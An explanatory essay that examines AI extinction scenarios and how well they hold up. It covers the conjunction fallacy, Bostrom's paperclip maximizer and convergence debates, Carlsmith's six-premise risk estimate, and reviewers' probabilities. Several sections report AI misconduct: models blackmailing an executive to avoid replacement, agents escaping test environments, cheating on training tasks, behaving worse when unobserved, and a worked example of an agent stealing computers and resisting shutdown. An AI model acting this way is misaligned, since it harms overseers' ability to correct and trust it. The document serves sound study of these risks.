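# AI Doomsday Scenarios: How They Are Built and How Well They Hold Up

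## What an AI doomsday scenario claims and how to test one

An AI doomsday scenario is a step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In some scenarios, an AI system designs an unstoppable disease or starts a nuclear war. In a well-known thought experiment, it turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Each step is a claim that must be true for the outcome to happen in that way.

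AI doomsday scenarios reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a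 superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures, including the heads of several major AI companies, had already given this warning in May 2023, when they signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

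Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and, as GDN Online noted, did not explain how future ones might wipe people out. Coxon did not explain this either, and Forlini complained that his post was vague and offered no proof or specific examples. In 2023, Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* had similarly found only "a generic sense of alarm" in that year's warnings. Coxon accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, but that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (quoted in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). The difficulty is real, and part of it comes from how probability works.

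### Three outcomes

People who talk about AI doom often mean different things by it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in support of Coxon that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improved, and wrote that "most people could die" as a result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set Christiano's words beside Hubinger's as if both described the same danger. But losing control, the death of most people and the death of everyone are separate claims that need separate evidence.

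*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three end states. Extinction means that everyone has died. Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but unable to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment also leaves people alive, perhaps even prosperous, but with no meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and no realistic way to regain it. All three are existential catastrophes, a term for extinction and any other outcome that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A society that has handed most of its decisions to AI systems but could still take them back is not permanently disempowered.

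The threshold for a catastrophic risk is far lower. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, sets it at ten million deaths, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Ten million is about one in eight hundred people now alive. A disaster a hundred times worse would kill a billion people and leave about seven billion alive.

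Evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster is not evidence that it could cause extinction, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. They also need a separate argument for each transition in the usual chain, which Sienicki and Sienicki lay out as follows: a hazardous AI process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and then recovery fails too.

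In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into the computer systems of real companies. Those incidents are good evidence about the early steps of a doomsday scenario, but they are no evidence about whether scattered survivors of a global disaster could carry on. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport expects real harm from agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. But he does not believe that agents running on today's kind of language model can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten human existence.

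A catastrophe could still make a later existential outcome more likely. Sotala suggests that a disaster might weaken institutions and make coordination harder, so that the next AI system to escape control does more damage than the first. This possibility is a reason to care about disasters that leave survivors, but it also adds a step to the scenario that requires its own evidence.

### Stories, arguments and forecasts

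Writers on AI doom produce three kinds of text, and readers easily take one for another.

A story describes one possible course of events. Sotala gives a short example that he calls the classic takeover. An AI becomes better at designing AI than its own programmers and uses this skill to improve itself very quickly. It escapes to the internet, secretly gathers influence and resources, and then attacks humanity so that it can carry out its plans undisturbed. A story like this can turn a general worry into something that people can check piece by piece, but it doesn't show how likely the events are.

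Sotala reduces a central argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to two premises: that an artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like ability) could become superintelligent, and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to identify a false premise. As worded, the premises support the conclusion that a takeover is possible, but leave open whether any AI would attempt one. Sotala objects that the premises are stronger than necessary, because an AI that was very good at cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people might do enormous damage while remaining mediocre at everything else.

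A forecast attaches a probability to an event, preferably with a deadline. Hubinger's reply of more than 10% within ten years was a forecast. It didn't include a scenario, and a person could accept his number while disbelieving every published scenario. Forecasters normally earn trust by being right many times, which nobody can do with human extinction, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* warns that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

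The most common mistake is to read a scenario as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, tried to prevent this in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a New York Times podcast. He called his text "just one particular scenario that was sort of like a best guess", and said that by the time of the interview he would guess 2028 instead. A missed date therefore does little to weaken the reasoning behind a scenario, and early events that match the scenario do not confirm its ending.

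Stories can still inform forecasts if used carefully. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out a formal procedure in which analysts write narratives of AI catastrophe in repeated rounds and infer from each how likely and how severe events of that kind might be. Each narrative must include every relevant intermediate event, among other conditions. Most published scenarios would probably not meet this condition, because the events they leave out tend to be hard to fill in.

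### Why detail convinces

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A happens in every case where both happen. Each detail added to a story is one more thing that has to come true, so a detailed story is never more probable than the same story without the details. It is nearly always less probable, although it usually feels more so.

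The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982, they tested for it among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (Tversky and Kahneman 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year.

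The forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension, so they rated the more demanding event more than three times as probable. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) A question about oil produced a smaller gap in the same direction. The average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices.

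Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge an event more likely when they are given a cause for it. A reader who hears of an invasion naturally thinks about how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the invasion happened, which is high, and loses sight of how unlikely the invasion is. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 1% and the chance of a break after an invasion is 40%. The chance of both is then 0.4%. The chance of a break for any reason is at least that high, since other quarrels might also cause one.

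The Istanbul result doesn't show that any one forecaster gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to the break that the first group had overlooked, in which case the mistake was the first group's low figure for the break alone. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the error within individuals. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group. Taking an event apart before judging it seems to help. When other students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the share making the error dropped to 31%. It fell to 11% when the question also asked for numbers of men out of a hundred instead of percentages.

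In *Burdensome Details*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known believers in AI doom, applied the finding to futurists. He warned that they might build plausible, detailed histories of the future from unsupported claims. This makes Coxon's difficulty look less like evasion. A specific scenario would have been more persuasive than his post but, as a prediction, less likely to come true. But because he didn't supply one, his readers had little to check.

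### Many routes to one outcome

An outcome can be more probable than any one story about how it happens, because other stories may lead to the same outcome. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the standard terms. In a conjunctive model, the disaster needs several conditions at once, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. For example, if five independent routes to the same outcome each have a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

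Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probabilities using scenarios will overestimate the chance that a plan made of likely steps will succeed, and underestimate the chance of an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways.

Sotala agrees with critics that the usual takeover story has "lots of burdensome details", and he wrote his paper to answer them by showing that many of those details could change. The AI need not escape. Its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, or keep it as an adviser whose advice nobody dares to overrule. There might be one AI or many, and power might shift in a sudden strike or over years. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) works backward from a transition to advanced AI that has gone very badly to the different scenarios that could have led there.

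Adding up the probabilities of routes also has limits. If all five routes in the example depend on one shared step, such as an AI with its own aims going undetected, and that step has a probability of 3%, the total cannot exceed 3%, however many routes share it. Routes can also be added together only if they lead to the same outcome. In one of Sotala's variants, several weak AI systems rebel early because each fears that a stronger rival will act first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them, so this variant counts toward the probability of catastrophe but not of extinction.

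In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, says he believes that most possible futures with very capable AI end in ruin, and that humanity survives only if many things all go right. Many critics think instead that doom is the outcome that depends on many conditions all being met. Probability theory cannot settle which of them is right, since the answer depends on what very capable AI systems would do if nobody took special care, and on how much care people take.

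### Four questions for any scenario

For every scenario, a reader can ask what it assumes, which of its steps people have already observed, what could stop it, and which outcome it reaches. Sotala's classic takeover scenario is a convenient first example.

The doomsday scenario assumes that an AI can improve itself far beyond its makers, that its aims conflict with theirs, and that it can prepare in secret. The scenario also assumes that developers try to confine the AI and fail, but this assumption is unnecessary because they might have many reasons to let it out.

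Parts of the escape step occurred in the incidents of summer 2026, but as best Newport can tell, the agents involved had hacking tools, few or no safeguards, and days to run without supervision. He contrasts them with ordinary coding agents. OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from these ordinary agents and found no high-severity incident. No one has observed the later steps, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

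Sienicki and Sienicki list the barriers that would have to fail for a doomsday scenario to happen: alignment, testing, containment, government, intervention and, finally, recovery. Blocking one essential step closes a route, but it lowers the overall risk only to the extent that the AI, or the people using it, cannot take another.

Sotala's story ends with humanity eliminated "as a dominant player on Earth", which is disempowerment rather than extinction. To end in extinction, it would need at least one more step, explaining why an AI that had already won would kill everyone who was left, and how it would find them.

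## The paperclip maximizer: harm without malice

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It offers a reason, missing from Sotala's takeover story, why an AI that already controls the Earth would kill the survivors. The AI would kill people without hating them, because they are made of useful matter and might try to switch it off, and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

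### What Bostrom said

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example twice. It first appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might serve humanity with no desire to rebel. Or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and it might resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, Bostrom describes how this could happen by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the AI's goals, and the AI turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

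Bostrom meant the paperclip maximizer as an example, not a prediction that anyone would build one. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example works because paperclips are an unlikely goal with little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Bostrom's 2003 paper still concludes that the safest course is probably to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help people survive other dangers, such as weapons built with nanotechnology.

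The argument became more threatening in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. There, an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi has reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself, and human beings are both possible threats and certain resources. Bostrom wrote that he could see "the outlines of an argument" for fearing existential catastrophe as the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the book never sets this argument out carefully and that Bostrom hedges most of his claims. One way to set it out is as follows:

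1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including one that gives no weight to human welfare.
2. Almost any final goal would give it reasons to gain resources, to avoid being shut down and to keep its goal unchanged.
3. A superintelligence that acted on those reasons could overcome human resistance.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence whose goal gave no weight to human welfare would put everyone in danger.

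An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

Premise 1 rests on the orthogonality thesis. As *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it, the thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

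The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then reasoning as if hostile AI were likely. The criticism is fair, because the conclusion in step 4 doesn't show how likely an AI is to have such a goal. A forecast of doom needs a further claim, such as the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training cannot instill the goals developers intend.

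Premise 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom kept the idea but thought the word "drive" suggested an inner urge. He notes that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing would interfere with many of their other aims. He lists five convergent goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring more resources.

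Keeping one's goals belongs on the list because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for the same reason, a superintelligence that began with a friendly goal could be relied on to keep it.

### A small example

Suppose a company gives an AI agent ten days to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. The agent has one computer, which produces a trillion digits a day. If it starts at once, it will finish with 10 trillion. If it first spends two days breaking into nine computers that belong to other people, it can run all ten machines for the remaining eight days and finish with 80 trillion. The goal is harmless and has nothing to do with other people's property, but theft produces eight times as many digits.

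The risk of getting caught might not change the agent's choice. Suppose that, if the owners notice the theft, they shut the agent down before it has calculated anything. The expected result of stealing is then 80 × (1 − *p*) trillion digits, where *p* is the probability of getting caught. This is more than 10 trillion whenever *p* is below 87.5%. An agent that cared only about the number of digits would steal the computers even with an 80% chance of getting caught. It would also have a reason to stop the company from switching it off on day five, because a shutdown then would halve the number of digits it could calculate honestly.

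Now suppose the company allows only two days. Breaking into the other computers would use up all the time and produce no digits, so the agent does better by just calculating.

Changing the goal can also remove the reason to steal. Suppose the agent again has ten days but needs only 8 trillion digits, with no credit for extra digits or for finishing early. Its own computer can produce them in eight days. Stealing would only add a risk of failure, and the agent would have no reason to resist if the company switched it off on day nine.

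A limited goal does not guarantee safety, however. If the agent's computer had a 5% chance of breaking down, stealing spares could make success more likely as long as the chance of getting caught was below 5%. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, if it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about.

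Whether an agent gains by acquiring resources therefore depends on how much its goal rewards doing more, how much time it has, and how hard the resources are to get. Bostrom himself says that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do so easily or faces rivals of similar power.

### Would a superintelligence question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They also accept the orthogonality thesis. But they argue that these claims use the word "intelligence" in different senses and so cannot be combined.

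To escape human control, a machine would need the same general intelligence humans have, but more of it. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so a machine with far more general intelligence should be able to as well. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it poses no threat to humanity because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

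Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. In the usual doomsday reasoning, the program can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider this thought but would have no reason to accept it. An agent needs a standard to decide whether another goal is better than its own, and its standard is the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximizer considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and its old goal will nearly always lead to more. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful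 AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changes its goal, and promises it a huge number of paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

This answers the charge that the argument uses two kinds of intelligence. An agent that plans on a global scale has to understand human ethics to predict what people will do, but it can understand ethics without caring about it. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility but doubt that moral insight can exist without any motivation to act on it. Häggström also leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. Bostrom had argued that even if such truths exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI could be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to understand them.

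But Häggström's reply works only for an agent with one fixed final goal that it uses to judge everything else, and he doubts whether humans have final goals at all. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) identifies a similar assumption in the book, that a superintelligence *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals. That is enough to make the paperclip maximizer possible, but whether real AI systems are built this way has to be tested by experiment.

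Philosophers disagree about whether even an agent with one clear goal must protect that goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require it to. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to pursue a goal it has.

### Do most goals lead to the same means?

Gallow's objection to premise 2 starts from the difference between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way to the shop.

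To find out how common such cases are, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and grants Bostrom two disputable assumptions: that Sia has desires at all, and that, unless someone designs them carefully, people should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Each desire is a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected value, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is.

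For any two actions, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. So before anyone knows what Sia wants, Sia is as likely to prefer leaving the computers alone as taking them.

When there are three or more actions, Sia is more likely to choose one whose results are predictable, because averaging over many possible outcomes pulls an action's expected value toward the middle. If the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. That square root is 1 for an action with one certain outcome and √(3 × (1/3)²), or about 0.58, for an action with three equally likely outcomes. The certain action is therefore more often the best of the available actions, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's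 probabilities of choosing each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow also finds that Sia is more likely to keep her current desires, as Bostrom expected, and to choose actions that leave her more choices later. But there is no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. Gallow concludes that these results support Bostrom's fear weakly at best, and that assessing the danger needs "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

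Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts are inadequate for this.

Defenders of convergence can reply that developers do not pick goals at random. They train agents to complete tasks, and money, computing power and time help with many of the tasks that customers will pay for. Gallow acknowledges that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary, but sets the point aside. The point helps both sides, because training makes an AI more likely to have goals that extra resources help achieve than if its goals were random, but also more likely to want something close to what its developers intended.

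### Amodei's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes a version of the convergence argument that is about training. Developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns this general lesson and applies it in the real world, at the expense of humans. Amodei calls this the intellectual basis for predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. (Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, makes power-seeking just one of six premises in a longer argument.)

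Amodei accepts that a large population of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. But he rejects the claim that training must lead them to choose this. In his view, pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong.

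According to Amodei, one hidden assumption is that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found that models' behavior is much messier. Models first pick up many humanlike motivations and characters, which Amodei calls personas, from a vast amount of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a completely new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out every method from the goal alone.

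If Amodei is right, AI has developed quite differently than Bostrom expected in 2012, when he thought an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This would make the paperclip maximizer a poor model of current AI systems, but it wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible.

Amodei's own worry is milder and, he thinks, more robust. Training produces many strange behaviors that nobody intended. Some will be coherent, persistent and destructive, at first on a small scale and later perhaps for humanity as a whole. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, rather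 than as a means to some other goal.

Amodei therefore considers misalignment a real risk, but not an inevitable one, or even a probable one from first principles. His version needs fewer assumptions than the paperclip argument but supports a weaker conclusion, because it gives no reason to expect that strange behavior will usually be an attempt to take control. Amodei also notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to handle longer tasks. Evidence that the models of 2025 were not single-minded is therefore only limited reassurance about later agents that work for weeks at a time.

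### Experiments on threatened models

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a test of whether models would harm people to protect a goal or themselves. Each of 16 models from several developers acted as an email agent at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, the model was told to serve American interests. Although nobody told it to threaten the executive in the scenario, it learned from the company's emails that he was having an affair and planned to replace it that day with a model that had opposing goals.

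Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Twelve of the 16 models did so in more than half of their runs. GPT-4o's rate was 15% and Qwen3-235B's was 9%. Llama 4 Maverick did not attempt blackmail until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. These rates describe models from 2025 or earlier and may not apply to newer ones.

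The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. No model misbehaved when both were absent, but either one alone caused harmful behavior in some models. The results with only a goal conflict fit the convergence thesis well, since the model harmed someone to protect its goal.

The threat of replacement fits less well, because in that version the model had no assigned goal and its replacement was a better performer with the same priorities. A pure maximizer should welcome a successor that will pursue its goal more effectively, and Bostrom had pointed out that software agents might care little about the survival of any particular copy. Models that resist such a replacement look more like Amodei's personas, perhaps copying how people and fictional robots behave when someone threatens them.

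Critics say such experiments are contrived, and much in Anthropic's account supports them. The researchers deliberately made harm look like the only way to succeed. For example, the emails implied that honest appeals to the executive had already failed and that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time. Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical options when these were available, and that it knew of no such behavior in real use when it published the results. Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate therefore applies to a situation in which it had almost no other way to protect its goal, and should not be used to estimate how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail someone.

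Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers may recognize only afterward. He cites an experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments, where Claude could cheat on its tasks although its instructions told it not to. After cheating, Claude "decided it must be a 'bad person'", as Amodei puts it, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments. If Claude had simply been maximizing its score, this change of wording would have been unlikely to make it behave better elsewhere.

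A model might also behave differently because it suspects a test. In another version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers told Claude to judge whether the situation was real before acting. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said the situation was a test. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, its behavior became worse. Both results suggest that even tests with artificial settings can make a model look safer than it is.

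## Carlsmith's six-step argument and how its probabilities multiply

The paperclip argument is an account of how an AI could endanger everyone, but it doesn't include a probability. Carlsmith (2021) estimated one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He divided the danger into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

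Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. His premises don't require an AI that rapidly improves itself or a single AI that dominates the world, so objections to those parts of Sotala's classic takeover scenario don't undermine his argument.

### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

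| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
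| Damage: some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. For three events, the rule is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The 40% for disempowerment is therefore Carlsmith's estimate for a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, not his overall estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity.

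Carlsmith based his 65% for feasibility on his colleagues' research, expert opinion and his own judgment. He put incentives at 80% because he thought planning and an understanding of power would help with much of the work people want AI to do. He left the other 20% for the chance that collections of specialized tools would do this work instead.

Carlsmith was less sure that alignment would be difficult. Developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behavior, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives of the systems they find. This makes it very hard to build an AI that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it. A system might pretend to be safe, but it would have to care about being released and avoid detection by people looking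 for this deception.

Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give warning before AI did a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He also expected companies to have strong reasons to avoid such a costly mistake. But he expected the least responsible developers to take the risk and others to follow to avoid falling behind.

People might regain control even after AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith imagined them responding with recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, and noted that accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. These responses could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from each accident, or if safe systems cost more and performed worse than risky ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years while they waited for a better opportunity.

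Carlsmith's argument ends with AI permanently disempowering humanity. He mentions extinction as one way this could happen but doesn't estimate its probability, so it is a mistake to quote his 5% as the chance of human extinction.

### Changing the numbers

If feasibility and incentives were both certain, the product would be 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 9.9%. The AI progress of 2026 comes close to justifying that certainty. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) thought that an AI that was truly good at programming or proving theorems would be "a hair's breadth" from human-level general intelligence. AI systems now do both at an expert level. The agents that broke into companies' computers in the summer of 2026 could plan, and the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment understood what they could gain by threatening an executive. People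 can still argue about whether any existing system meets Carlsmith's whole definition, but his deadline is more than 40 years away.

The incentives are also clear, since companies already compete to sell agents that plan and act for their customers. Specialized tools might still turn out to be cheaper or safer for most jobs, but this doubt hardly affects the result. With both premises at 95% instead of 100%, the product is 8.9%.

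Carlsmith's last four probabilities were already conditional on the first two premises, so they need not change just because those premises came true, though they may need to change if that happened early. Carlsmith took some comfort in the fact that researchers might have 50 years to learn how to control AI systems' objectives. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers lose most of that time, which is a reason to put the probability of alignment difficulty above 40%. Soares told Carlsmith that he would be much more optimistic if human-level AI came after 2070.

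In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even certainty about the first two premises would bring the product only to 9.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about some of the later ones as well. In a reply to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because a world in which AI did a trillion dollars of damage might already be close to losing control.

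Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on their product. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12.0%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. The higher result is more than six times the lower one, yet it would be hard to defend an estimate of 40% against someone who preferred 30% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he found plausible, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had more general doubts, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it.

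### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Twelve of them allowed it to publish their estimates, of which seven were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it.

The reviewers included the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Soares, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, about the premises. The table gives their median answers. Reviewers did not always get their overall estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the premises.

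| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
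| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

Thorstad estimated the probability of catastrophe at about one in five million, while Kokotajlo thought it was more likely than not. They hardly disagreed about whether APS systems were feasible, but Kokotajlo's figure for alignment difficulty was 750 times Thorstad's, and his figure for disempowerment was 190 times as high. If Thorstad had used Kokotajlo's numbers for these two premises and kept his own for the other four, he would have gotten 3.1%, not far from Carlsmith's estimate.

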